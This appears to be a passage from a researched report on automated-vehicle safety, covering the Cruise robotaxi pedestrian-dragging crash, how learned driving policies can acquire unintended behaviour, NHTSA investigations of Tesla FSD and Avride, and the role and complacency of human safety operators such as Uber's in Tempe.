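NHTSA based the proposal partly on preliminary tests of 2025 models, which had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. In 2024, Ford did not expect its own system to work in these conditions. The agency's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". Perez (2026) reports in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* that Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the proposal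 "an unnecessary delay". The standard also faces a legal challenge in the federal appeals court in Washington. That case was on hold in spring 2026, according to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, an analysis by the US law firm Nelson Mullins.

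## A safety manoeuvre in the wrong situation: the Cruise pedestrian dragging

Unlike the two Fords, the Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco braked, but too late to avoid hitting a pedestrian. It came to a complete stop with her underneath. A twentieth of a second later it moved again to get out of the traffic lane, and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). She survived with severe injuries.

Most of the public evidence comes from a filing that Cruise (2024) made to California's utilities regulator. It contains two reports that Cruise commissioned, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel on the company's dealings with officials and one by the engineering consultancy Exponent on the crash. Exponent relied on Cruise's data, and the public version omits many technical details, including much of the section on how the car responds to a collision. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, by the Carnegie Mellon University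 safety engineer Philip Koopman (2024), combines the timelines from both reports.

### Before the impact

At 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, the empty robotaxi and a human-driven Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light, with the robotaxi in the lane nearer the kerb. After the light turned green, the pedestrian stepped into the crosswalk on the far side of the intersection, against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane and entered the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way.

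| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | Event | Robotaxi's speed |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | The pedestrian enters the crosswalk | 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane | 13.5 mph |
| −4.7 | She stops in the Nissan's lane | 15.0 mph |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph | 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, 6.55 metres ahead of it | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi's software commands braking and steering | 19.1 mph |
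| 0 | The robotaxi hits her | 18.6 mph |
| +1.78 | The robotaxi stops | 0 |
| +1.83 | It starts to pull over | Up to 7.7 mph |
| +8.8 | It stops for good | 0 |

Cruise used a deep-learning model to predict how other road users would move. While the pedestrian was crossing in front of the robotaxi, the software predicted that she would be out of its lane by the time it arrived, so the car kept accelerating. That prediction was correct, but acting on it left the car less time to deal with anything unexpected. If the robotaxi had instead held its speed at 13.5 mph once she left its lane, it would have been about 13 metres from her when she landed in front of it. That is about 2.2 seconds away instead of 0.78. (This is a rough estimate, which assumes that the car accelerated steadily between the recorded speeds.)

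Koopman considers the acceleration inconsistent with California law, under which a driver approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk "shall reduce the speed of the vehicle". This is arguable, because the same sentence allows the driver to take "any other action" necessary to protect the pedestrian. The police report cited the Nissan's driver and the pedestrian for violations, and found the driver most at fault.

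By 4.8 seconds before the robotaxi hit the pedestrian, the paths it predicted for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision between them. But the software only checked whether either path would conflict with the robotaxi's own. It did not account for the possibility that the Nissan would hit the pedestrian, or for where she might end up if it did.

The Nissan carried her for 1.7 seconds before she came off it and landed in the robotaxi's lane. Within a second of the Nissan's impact, the robotaxi's software had stopped tracking her consistently. It detected an imminent collision with "occupied space" 0.41 seconds before the robotaxi hit her and sent the braking command 0.16 seconds later. The braking slowed the car by only 0.5 mph before impact.

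In a blog post, Cruise wrote that its car "unavoidably struck her". Exponent more cautiously concluded that the collision "may not have been avoidable" even if the software had reacted when the Nissan hit her. That is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own calculation that the car could have avoided her by braking as late as 0.78 seconds before impact. If the car had reacted to the Nissan's collision, it would have had about two seconds to spare. If it had waited until she landed in its lane, it would have had to brake immediately. Braking slightly later would still have made the impact less severe, but Exponent did not calculate by how much.

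### From a side impact to a pull-over

After a collision, Cruise's software chose between pulling over and staying put. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) says that the choice depended on factors such as who else was involved, which part of the car was hit and how severe the collision seemed. In San Francisco, the process went roughly like this:

1. The car's front bumper touched the pedestrian, and the software detected a collision.
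2. The software classified the other party. For this purpose it had only two categories: motor vehicles and other large objects, and everything else. It treated everything in the second category as a person, so it did not matter here that it no longer consistently recognised her as a pedestrian.
3. To work out which part of the car was hit, the software used the object's tracked position just before impact. The lidar units that it relied on could see only her raised leg, which was bent up and out towards the next lane. The tracked position was wrong, and the software recorded a side impact.
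4. For a side impact, the software chose an "outermost lane stop", which meant pulling over, instead of an emergency stop.
5. The car was already in the outermost lane, so it had no need to move. But the software's map had the edge of that lane labelled wrongly, and the car set off to find an acceptable place to stop.

The wide-angle camera on the car's left side captured the pedestrian's feet and lower legs from the impact until the final stop. The software briefly detected her legs but never classified or tracked them. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* infers that Cruise had not trained the software on images of legs sticking out from under a car. The public part of Exponent's analysis does not explain the failure.

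About two seconds into the pull-over, the car's traction control responded to the resistance of her body. One rear wheel was also turning differently from the others, and two seconds later the mismatch had grown large enough to put the car into a "degraded state", Cruise's term for a car with one or more detected failures. The software therefore stopped the car as if part of it had malfunctioned, without recognising that a person was underneath.

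Exponent calls this an immediate stop, but it took another three seconds. According to Quinn Emanuel, a Cruise car could travel up to 100 feet, or a whole block, looking for a safe place to stop. Without the wheel check, the car might therefore have dragged the pedestrian much further.

### The minimal risk condition

The pull-over was meant to bring the car to a *minimal risk condition*, the stable stopped state that an automated vehicle is supposed to reach when it cannot or should not continue. As Koopman points out, SAE requires a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, but not necessarily the option with the lowest risk, despite the name. California's definition does not mention collisions and describes a "low-risk operating condition" that the vehicle resorts to when the automated system fails or a human does not take over when asked.

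Cruise used the term "minimal risk condition" for both the pull to the side, which dragged the pedestrian, and the final stop, which ended the dragging. It told California officials that the collision triggered the first minimal risk condition and that an additional one then brought the car to its final stop.

Pulling over is usually sensible. A driverless car that stops in a traffic lane may get hit from behind or block an ambulance, and a human driver who scraped another car's door would normally pull over too. Koopman's *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* reports that San Francisco's emergency responders had made dozens of complaints about robotaxis blocking roads and disrupting emergency scenes. It suggests that this criticism may have led Cruise to make its cars pull over immediately, but the published investigation gives no reason beyond reaching a minimal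 risk condition.

Cruise treated pulling over as the safest response to only some malfunctions. Its scale for malfunctions had five levels, and the car moved less as it lost more of its abilities. At the third level, the car could still pull over at the side of the road. At the fourth, it slowed gradually while steering away from high-risk places such as intersections. At the fifth, it stopped quickly in its lane.

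That makes sense if the problem is the car's ability to drive. On 2 October the steering, brakes and sensors were all working, but the software had the wrong position for someone the car had just hit, and the malfunction scale had no level for that kind of error.

### The facts the rule depended on

To decide whether it was safe to move, the software needed to establish what the car had hit and where that person or object was now. This is how its information compared with reality:

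| Fact | In the software | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| What the car hit | A person, by default | A person |
| Where the impact was | Side | Front |
| Where the person was after the car stopped | Not tracked | Under the car |
| Whether the car was in the outermost lane | No | Yes |
| Why one wheel turned differently | Malfunction | A person was obstructing it |

The software got the first fact right because Cruise's engineers had chosen a cautious default. That default helped make the car brake but could not prevent the pull-over, because the rule also relied on the point of impact.

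The system used the point of impact as a proxy for where the person had ended up. Cruise's engineers presumably gave side impacts a milder response because someone who bumps into the side of a car is more likely to end up beside it than under it. But even when the system correctly identifies a side impact, moving the car may be unsafe.

A May 2025 incident in San Francisco involving Zoox, another robotaxi company, shows why. Someone on an electric scooter hit a stopped Zoox robotaxi and fell to the ground beside it. The robotaxi then started to move but did not touch the rider. According to Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), the software could lose track of a person lying next to the robotaxi when it was stopped or moving at less than 0.5 metres per second, and the robotaxi could then drive off. Zoox recalled the software on 270 vehicles.

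Cruise's car also allowed almost no time to gather better information before pulling over. It contacted the company's remote assistance centre in Arizona but did not wait for a reply. Staff connected within about five seconds of the impact, and one of them saw that the car "was already pulling over to the side". Notes from an internal Cruise meeting the next morning attribute the manoeuvre to remote staff rating the collision as minor, but the timing rules this out because the car had set off before they connected.

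### Why a fallback needs a correct picture

Pulling over is safe if there is nobody under the car or in its way, and can be disastrous if there is. The safety of a fallback manoeuvre therefore depends on the information used to choose it. That information is likely to be at its worst just after a collision, because the impact may have moved people suddenly, the car's body may hide them, and the software has probably been trained on few similar cases.

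Staying stopped requires less information than pulling over, because the software does not have to find the edge of the lane or a clear path to it. A stationary car also cannot drag anyone. Stopping can still be the wrong choice, for example on a railway crossing, and the Cruise car's final stop left a rear tyre on the pedestrian's legs.

Koopman concludes from the crash that a car should not move until the position of every vulnerable road user, including anyone who may be underneath the car, is unambiguous. He also argues that the system has to cope with mapping errors, since some are inevitable.

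The event was very rare. Cruise estimated that this problem could cause another collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. The day after the crash, the company's engineering and safety teams asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a quick fix. Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, called the crash an "edge case", and he and the chief operating officer decided to keep the cars running. The cars ran until late October, when California suspended Cruise's permits after the company failed to fully disclose the dragging.

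Koopman replies that road safety is largely about preventing rare events, which is why people commonly count deaths per 100 million miles. By Cruise's estimate, this single flaw would cause between one and ten dangerous collisions over that distance. At two million miles a week, which Waymo's fleet drove in late 2025, that would mean one every 5 to 50 weeks.

How rare the event seems also depends on how narrowly one describes it. Cruise staff called the scenario an "insane hypothetical", and pedestrians rarely tumble over one car and land in front of another. But Koopman considers it quite foreseeable that a car will knock a pedestrian into another lane. In a similar case in Dallas in August 2026, a man died after a car knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to police quoted in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). A broader description,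 such as a person on the ground close to a stopped robotaxi, would also include the Zoox incident.

When a situation is rare, engineers also have few chances to discover that the fallback for it is flawed. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), which closed the agency's investigation of Cruise, counts 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians, only five of which involved a collision. Engineers therefore had far fewer chances to observe what Cruise's software did after hitting a pedestrian than how it avoided hitting one.

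Quinn Emanuel concluded that the accident would not have happened if the Nissan had not hit the pedestrian first. Koopman accepts this as "narrowly true", but the Nissan's driver had no part in the decision to pull over. He adds that robotaxis will inevitably encounter crashes that other people cause, and their developers have to plan for them.

The objection is much stronger for the first impact than for the dragging. Exponent judged that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit the pedestrian too. But it wrote that an alert driver would have noticed the impact and "would not have continued driving without further investigating the situation".

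Stopping in traffic has its own risks, and robotaxis can cause crashes by being too cautious. NHTSA found that hard braking by Zoox's automated vehicles had contributed to four collisions with vulnerable road users, three of which caused injuries. But that evidence concerns sudden braking, and Cruise's car had already stopped.

Koopman agrees that robotaxis should generally clear traffic lanes quickly, but thinks a brief wait for remote assistance is justified after a collision. The threshold formula from earlier supports this view. If driving off with someone trapped is 10,000 times as bad as needlessly blocking a lane for a minute, the car should stay put when the chance that someone is trapped is more than about 1 in 10,000. The chance is likely to be far higher than that after a frontal or side collision with something the software treats as a person.

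Waiting would not have guaranteed a good decision. One remote worker reported seeing the "ped flung onto hood of AV" and hearing the bumps, yet Cruise initially classified the crash as minor. Koopman warns that remote staff may struggle to understand a crash scene through sensors that the crash may have damaged. So a car that asks for help should stay where it is until someone gives a clear answer.

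### What "no failure" leaves open

Exponent found no evidence of a hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash, which makes it less likely that replacing a part or fixing a coding bug would have helped. Even so, Cruise wrote in its recall filing that the software could make the car pull over when this was "not the desired post-collision response". Unlike in Tesla's rolling-stop recall, the company's own description of the defect establishes a gap between intent and behaviour.

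Changing one part of the system at a time shows where that gap could have been closed:

- **The tracked position.** With an accurate position for the pedestrian, the software would have recorded a frontal impact and chosen an emergency stop. Better perception could therefore have prevented the dragging.
- **The map.** If the lane edge had been labelled correctly, the car would already have been in an acceptable place to stop and would probably have stayed there. But this would have worked only because the car happened to be in the outermost lane. From an inner lane, the same rule could have made it drag her towards the kerb.
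- **The rule.** If Cruise had required the car to stay put after hitting anything that might be a person, neither the wrong position nor the wrong map would have mattered.
- **The learned prediction.** More cautious driving towards the crosswalk might have prevented the first impact, and with it everything that followed. It would have done nothing to make the pull-over rule safer in other collisions.

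The map error complicates the statement that nothing was broken. Exponent evidently did not count it as a software fault, but a map that mislabels a lane is wrong in the ordinary sense and can be corrected without judging what the designers intended. But the map error was only one contributing factor. According to Exponent, the root cause of the car's movement after the crash was that the system misclassified the collision as a side impact. Koopman treats the case as an example of functional insufficiency in the ISO sense.

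People appear to have specified the pull-over rule, although the redactions hide its exact form. The rule relied on a perception system that had failed to track the pedestrian through an unfamiliar sequence of events. The learned prediction model affected the car's speed when it hit her, but nothing in the record suggests that the car had learned to pull over after collisions by imitating human drivers.

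This problem affected the whole fleet because every car ran software with the same collision rules. In its recall (NHTSA number 23E-086), Cruise reported the defect in all 950 units covered.

The remedy was an update to the collision-detection software. Cruise stated that with the update the car "would have remained stationary" on 2 October, but did not explain in the filing what it had changed. If Cruise only improved the estimate of where an impact occurred, the car could still pull over with someone underneath whenever that estimate was wrong. The remedy would cover more situations if Cruise also changed the rule to keep the car stationary when the situation was unclear. Cruise installed the update in its supervised test fleet and planned to add it to the driverless cars before they returned to service. By the time NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2025, Cruise had ceased operations.

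## Driving behaviour learned from data

Uber's engineers wrote the rule that discarded tracking history, Ford's chose the speed cut-off, and people at Cruise appear to have specified the pull-over. A developer can instead train the *driving policy*, the part of the software that turns a view of the road into steering and speed, without having to write rules for merging or red lights. The policy learns its behaviour from the examples or scores used in training, so it can learn bad behaviour that no engineer chose.

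### Copying human drivers

In imitation learning, a developer records people driving and trains a network to do what they did. For each recorded moment, the network receives the camera images and proposes a path for the next few seconds. Training adjusts the network's weights to shrink the distance between that path and the one the human took. This objective favours safe and lawful driving only to the extent that the recorded drivers drove that way.

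If eight out of ten drivers in the recordings roll through a certain stop sign, a network that predicts a full stop there will usually score worse than one that predicts a roll. Developers can remove violations from the data, but they have to find them first and decide which ones to keep. They may want the car to learn to cross a double yellow line to get around a broken-down truck, for example. A rolling stop alone isn't enough to establish that a car learned the behaviour from data, since Tesla's engineers produced rolling stops with a written list of conditions.

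A network trained to copy human drivers can also drive in ways that none of them did. Suppose half the recorded drivers pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right. A network that outputs a single path and minimises its average squared distance from the recorded paths will output one down the middle, into the obstacle. Many newer networks avoid this by outputting several possible paths with a probability for each.

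### Causal confusion

A network can match recorded human driving by relying on a cue that accompanies the right action without causing it, an error called causal confusion. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network whose input includes the light may learn to brake when it is on. This rule predicts the driver's braking in the recordings very well, but when the network is driving, the light stays off until the network brakes, so the light can't prompt it to start braking.

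A car's own past movement can mislead a network in the same way as the dashboard light. De Haan and colleagues cite driving results in which networks that also received past observations predicted human actions better on held-out recordings but drove worse. Human drivers mostly keep doing what they were doing a moment ago, so a network can predict their actions very well by assuming they will continue, until something changes.

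In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, Santana and colleagues (2019) describe a fault they found in a driving simulator and called the inertia problem. A car that is stationary in the training data usually stays stationary at the next moment, because it is waiting at a light or in traffic. Their network learned to associate low speed with not accelerating. As a result, the simulated car sometimes stopped and failed to set off again, although nobody had programmed it to wait.

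The same mechanism could, hypothetically, make a car run a red light. When a light turns green, the cars in the next lane start to move, so a network might learn to go when they do. It would then run the red light whenever the next lane got a green arrow and its own lane did not. A developer could test for this by replaying the scene with the neighbouring cars edited out.

### From the recording to the road

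The training recordings contain the situations that competent human drivers got into, but once the network drives, it has to deal with the results of its own mistakes. If it drifts half a metre towards the kerb, the resulting view is rare in the data, and its next decision may be worse.

As a rough illustration, suppose a network makes ten decisions a second and gets one in 10,000 wrong in familiar situations. Over a minute, or 600 decisions, it would make 0.06 mistakes on average. If it never recovered from a mistake, the first one would make every later decision in that minute bad too. That is about 300 decisions on average, so the expected number of bad decisions would rise to about 18. Doubling the length of the drive would roughly quadruple that number. Real networks often recover, so this is close to a worst case.

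Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) tested a remedy called DAgger in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. They let the learner drive, had an expert supply the correct action for each situation it reached, added these examples to the training data and retrained the learner. In a kart-racing game, the learner stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds. Adding more laps driven by the human did not help as much, because those laps were too similar to one another. The method is harder to use on public roads, where a half-trained network's mistakes are dangerous.

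Developers can also be misled by the way they measure progress. An *open-loop* test compares a network's proposed path with the recorded human one, while a *closed-loop* test lets the software drive in a simulator and live with the consequences. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) ran both kinds on the nuPlan benchmark for *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*. Scores are out of 100, and the other simulated cars react to the one being tested:

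| Planner | Matching recorded driving | Driving in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Simple learned network | 86 | 54 |
| Mostly hand-written planner | 42 | 92 |

The planner that resembled human driving less drove far better, so a developer who judged the two by similarity to human driving would have picked the wrong one. The comparison doesn't show that written rules are always better, because the authors designed the hand-written planner knowing what makes a good closed-loop score.

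Later work has narrowed the gap in simulation. *LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) examined networks that learn from a simulated expert. The expert reacted to road users that the learner's sensors could not detect, and the learner had to copy those reactions. Reducing such differences between expert and learner helped the paper's network reach a driving score of 95 out of 100 on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark.

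### Learning from a score

Reinforcement learning does not require the program to match a human driver at every moment. The program drives during training, so it practises recovering from its own mistakes. But developers have to design a reward that scores its driving, which is difficult, and they need a simulator that is accurate in the ways that affect what the program learns.

The behaviour of the other simulated drivers is one of those ways. If they always brake for a car that cuts in, cutting in carries no penalty, and the program may learn to do it routinely. On a real road, some drivers will not brake. The car would then drive too aggressively even if the score were exactly what the designers wanted.

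Many developers combine imitation with reinforcement learning. *RAD* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) first trained a camera-based network to imitate human drivers, then gave it reinforcement learning in three-dimensional replicas of real streets. The network collided about a third as often as comparable networks trained only by imitation. The score used in reinforcement learning penalised hitting moving or stationary objects and deviating from the human driver's path or heading. No penalty covered traffic lights, so the network had to learn to obey them from the human examples. The other cars in the replicas followed their recorded paths regardless of what the network did, so it could not learn how they would respond to being cut off.

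Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a driving policy without human driving data in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*. Copies of the policy drove among each other for 1.6 billion simulated kilometres, and the trained policy averaged 17.5 years of continuous simulated driving between incidents. The researchers varied the weights in the score during training, so the same trained policy could drive more cautiously or aggressively depending on its settings. The policy received the positions of other road users directly, so the result provides little evidence about mistakes in reading camera images.

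### Red lights and opposing lanes

Tesla's Level 2 system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), is an obvious place to look for learned violations. Tesla's release notes for version 12, which reached customers widely in early 2024, describe a single network trained on millions of video clips. The network replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code for driving on city streets.

In October 2025 NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE25012, of traffic violations by cars using FSD. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) counts 58 incidents, with 14 crashes and 23 injuries, among an estimated 2.9 million vehicles. Most of the incidents fall into two groups. In one, the car went through a red light, which led to six reported crashes with other vehicles. In the other, it entered an opposing lane, crossed a double yellow line or tried to turn the wrong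 way into a road.

The count is weak evidence of how often FSD breaks the law, because NHTSA did not yet have the number of miles driven. The evaluation also covers every version sold as FSD (Beta) or FSD (Supervised), some of which predate version 12. Even if Tesla's description of version 12 is complete, a violation by an earlier version could have come from hand-written code.

At least some cars appear to have stopped fully at the red light and then driven into the intersection. Several incidents happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland, and NHTSA took this as a sign that the problem might be repeatable. That points to something about the place, such as the position of its lights. It does not settle which part of the system went wrong:

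| Possible cause | What Tesla's records might contain |
|---|---|
| The software misread the light | A green light, or no light |
| The map linked the wrong light to the lane | The correct colour of a light for another lane |
| The learned policy followed another cue | A red light and a plan to go |
| A written rule or setting allowed the car to go | A red light and a plan to go |

The last two would look the same unless Tesla also explained how the software chose its plan. In a system built around one network, the light shown on the driver's screen may not be what determined the car's path.

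NHTSA asked Tesla for much of this evidence in December 2025, by which time the agency had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and 4 media reports. Its *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) requested a timeline for each crash, starting 30 seconds before the first violation. The agency asked what FSD perceived, whether that was accurate, whether it conflicted with the map, and what the car planned to do. It also asked about conflicts between the system's plan and what it displayed to the driver.

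To answer NHTSA's information request, Tesla had to review 8,313 records by hand, at about 300 a day, according to the agency's January *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026). It had found the records by searching for words that might describe a traffic violation. After that review, it expected to process only ten incidents a week. In a March memo with the same title, NHTSA extended the deadline for the crash timelines to 17 April 2026. The agency does not appear to have upgraded or closed the evaluation since. If the evaluation is still open, it passed the agency's eight-month target in June.

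NHTSA wrote in the document opening its investigation that Tesla had "taken action to address the issue" at the Joppa intersection, but did not say what action. Tesla could have corrected a map, added a rule or retrained the network on more examples from the site. The public record therefore does not show whether the cars learned to run this light by copying people.

### Driving into glare and dust

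The other main FSD investigation concerns how the system performs when its cameras' view is poor. Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021, and introduced software that was supposed to detect when the view had deteriorated. NHTSA opened its evaluation in October 2024 and upgraded it to an engineering analysis, EA26002, on 18 March 2026. By then it had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. Electrek reported that the upgraded investigation covered about 3.2 million vehicles and that NHTSA was looking at six more incidents.

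According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. The agency found further crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla started updating the detection software in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes.

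The fatal crash happened in November 2023, before version 12 was widely available, so it is weak evidence about end-to-end driving. Part of the problem is also a sensor limit, since a camera facing into the sun may not capture the car ahead, whether people wrote the driving policy or it was learned from data. The question about intent is why the software kept driving as if the camera's view were clear.

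NHTSA's latest known letter to Tesla, from July 2026, treats that software as something trained. In NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), the agency asked about two versions, called Legacy Vision Failsafe and Vision Failsafe Ranker. For each it requested:

- the size of the training, validation and test sets, and how many examples contained fog, glare or airborne dust
- the numbers of correct detections, false alarms, misses and correct rejections
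- the threshold at which the software classified visibility as degraded, and the reasons for any changes to it
- ten randomly chosen training examples for each condition that triggers the failsafe.

The regulator's questions suggest a learned classifier with a cut-off that people chose, although Tesla's answers could correct that picture. The answers would also help to separate two explanations for a failure to detect dust. If the training data contained almost no dust, the classifier may never have learned to recognise it. If the classifier usually gave dust a high score but engineers had set an even higher cut-off, their setting was at fault.

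NHTSA also asked which updates since April 2023 had reduced unnecessary braking in poor visibility, how Tesla achieved this, and whether misses had increased as a result. Its examples of methods included "threshold tuning" and "dataset expansion". The Uber and Ford cases involved the same trade-off between false alarms and misses. With learning, engineers can now shift the balance by choosing training examples as well as by changing a numerical threshold.

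Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026, but the public may never see them. Tesla requested confidentiality for its entire response to an earlier set of questions in the same investigation. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) states that no public version of that response exists.

### "Inappropriate assertiveness"

In May 2026 NHTSA opened an evaluation of Avride, a developer with about 200 automated vehicles, some of which carry passengers for Uber in Dallas. Every vehicle had an operator in the driver's seat. NHTSA's *Automated Driving System (ADS) conflict avoidance, driving behavior competence and assertiveness* (2026) lists 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin, with one alleged minor injury. Videos showed vehicles changing lanes into other cars, failing to slow for stopped or slow traffic, and hitting stationary objects that stuck out into the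 lane.

The agency wrote that this "may indicate inappropriate assertiveness and insufficient competence", which are different problems. Suppose a car changes lanes whenever it estimates at least an 80% chance that the driver behind will make room. If it estimated 82% and crashed, it took a substantial risk that its design allowed, and a stricter threshold would have prevented the lane change. If it estimated 99% when the true chance was 30%, it misjudged the other driver, and a slightly stricter threshold would not have prevented the lane change.

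Any of the methods described above could produce an assertive car. It might copy people who push into small gaps, practise among simulated drivers who always yield, or follow a planner in which an engineer gave too much weight to progress. NHTSA does not say which, if any, applied to Avride. The agency used "assertiveness" to describe what it saw on video, so the word is not evidence of a setting with that name.

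Avride replied that most vehicles were moving slowly and that other road users had triggered many of the events (Carrier Management, 2026). In August, Avride recalled the software on 223 vehicles. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026) attributes the defect to "scenario-dependent constraints" under which the system could make inaccurate lateral manoeuvres "with high confidence". Read literally, this wording fits misjudgement better than deliberate risk-taking, but it is vague, and the report does not mention training data, a learned policy or a changed setting.

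The remedy added constraints to the software, which now restricts which lanes the car may move into and blocks a lane change when it identifies a potential conflict. Engineers can add such constraints to either a learned or a hand-written planner, so the remedy does not show what caused the behaviour. Blocking a lane change also depends on the software identifying the conflict, which it may have failed to do before.

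Avride finished installing these constraints on 27 April, nine days before NHTSA opened its evaluation. The recall report covers only sideways movements. It does not describe a remedy for failing to slow for a stopped vehicle in the same lane, which NHTSA is also investigating. The agency aims to complete the evaluation in January 2027.

### Brittle rules and readable ones

Supporters of learned driving can cite the Tempe crash. A network that chose a path from the last few seconds of sensor data would have had access to Elaine Herzberg's sideways movement however it classified her, and engineers would not have had to list jaywalking as a goal. This is a good argument against Uber's particular rule, but the network would still have needed suitable training examples. If it had been trained mostly on people at crosswalks, it might have learned a shortcut as brittle as Uber's hand-written rules.

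Driving systems that learn from data also keep some written rules. Avride fixed its lane changes by adding constraints, and NHTSA's questions suggest that Tesla's visibility check has a threshold. Developers have good reason to keep such rules, because a constraint can take effect without retraining the whole policy and an engineer can say exactly what it forbids.

The opposing argument is that when driving behaviour is learned, investigators can no longer read the rule the car followed. For Tempe, the NTSB described Uber's braking rule precisely enough for an outsider to estimate how fast the car would have hit Herzberg if each part of the rule had been different. A network with millions of weights contains no comparable rule. Counts of training examples can explain why a network generally performs poorly in dust, but not why it failed to detect one particular car.

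This argument overstates how much investigators could read before. The NTSB never explained why Uber's classifier kept changing its classifications. A company can also keep a written rule secret as easily as a trained network. The exact pull-over rule in Cruise's system, which people apparently wrote, is withheld from the public version of the company's report. Tesla listed all seven conditions for its rolling stop in 2022, but a year later it gave no cause for similar behaviour.

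Investigators can also experiment on a network whose workings they cannot interpret. For Joppa, Tesla could replay the recorded approach with the light changed to green, the neighbouring cars removed or the map corrected, and see which change made the car stay put. That could identify the cue the network relied on. These tests require the original sensor data and the exact software version, and badly edited images could cause new errors.

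Some developers are training driving models to write out their reasoning alongside the planned path, as in Nvidia's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025). Reinforcement learning improved the agreement between that model's reasoning and its path by 37%, so the two did not always agree beforehand. An investigator could use the written reasoning as a lead, but would still have to check it by experiment.

On this evidence, learning from data does more to address the problem with Uber's prediction rule than to help prove that a repair works. If a written rule had sent cars through the red light in Joppa, an engineer could read the corrected rule and work out which other intersections it affected. With a learned policy, Tesla would have to test the retrained network at other intersections, and choose them without knowing exactly what the old network had learned.

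## The human supervisor as part of the design

The designers counted on a person to catch what the software missed, whether people wrote the driving rules or the software learned them. Uber paid an operator to sit behind the wheel, Ford relied on the driver, and Waymo uses remote staff who respond to requests for help from its driverless cars. These people were part of the design, so its safety depended on how well they performed.

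### One operator in Tempe

Until autumn 2017 Uber put two people in each test car. One sat behind the wheel and watched the road, while the other sat in the passenger seat and logged anything unusual on a laptop. Uber then moved the logging to a tablet on the dashboard and gave both jobs to the person behind the wheel. It told the NTSB that this let it run more cars. The remaining operator now had to look away from the road occasionally to use the tablet, and had no colleague to notice if they were looking at something else.

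The operator in the Tempe crash was looking at her phone. Streaming records show that her account played a television show continuously from 9:16 p.m. until just after the crash at 9:58. During the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the phone. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds, one loop earlier on the stretch of Mill Avenue where the crash later happened. She looked down again six seconds before impact and looked up about one second before it. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet, but it recorded no input from her in the last 19 minutes.

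Uber could detect this sort of behaviour with the inward-facing cameras in its cars. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it used the video to catch 18 operators breaking its phone policy. It fired nine and retrained the other nine, although its rules made phone use at the wheel a firing offence. But supervisors rarely checked the video unless someone had reported a problem, so they may have missed many more violations. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's video. Uber had given her a bonus for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

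The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator "would likely have had sufficient time" to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The car came out of a curve 74 metres and 3.9 seconds before impact, and the NTSB calculated that a driver who braked fully within 1.9 seconds of leaving the curve would have stopped in time. That limit looks cautious, because at the 0.92 g deceleration that police measured, the car needed about 22 metres to stop and could have travelled the other 52 metres, for about 2.6 seconds, before braking. In a simulator study by Horrey and Wickens (2007), which the NTSB cites in its Ford report, drivers who had glanced away only briefly took an average of 1.5 seconds to respond to a hazard.

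Those drivers were controlling the car themselves, whereas a supervisor also has to decide whether the car will brake on its own. In an emergency, Uber expected its operators to intervene only if a collision was truly imminent, not because the software had misclassified something. Within Uber's braking limits, the car needed about 42 metres to stop from 45 mph, while an operator braking hard needed about 22. An operator who waited until the last point at which the car could have stopped by itself would therefore have had about 20 metres, or one second, to realise that it wouldn't and to brake.

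The car gave no alert while it withheld braking. About 19 minutes earlier, it had alerted the same operator that the automated system was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. She could evidently respond to a warning, but Uber's design required her to notice the failure without one.

### Automation complacency

People who supervise a system that usually works tend to monitor it less closely over time, which researchers call automation complacency. They also become worse at detecting failures as failures become rarer. In principle, this can cancel out an improvement in the software. Suppose a system makes a dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles and its supervisor catches 99% of them, so one gets through every 100,000 miles. If engineers make the system ten times more reliable but the supervisor relaxes and catches only 80%, one mistake gets through every 50,000 miles, twice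 as often as before.

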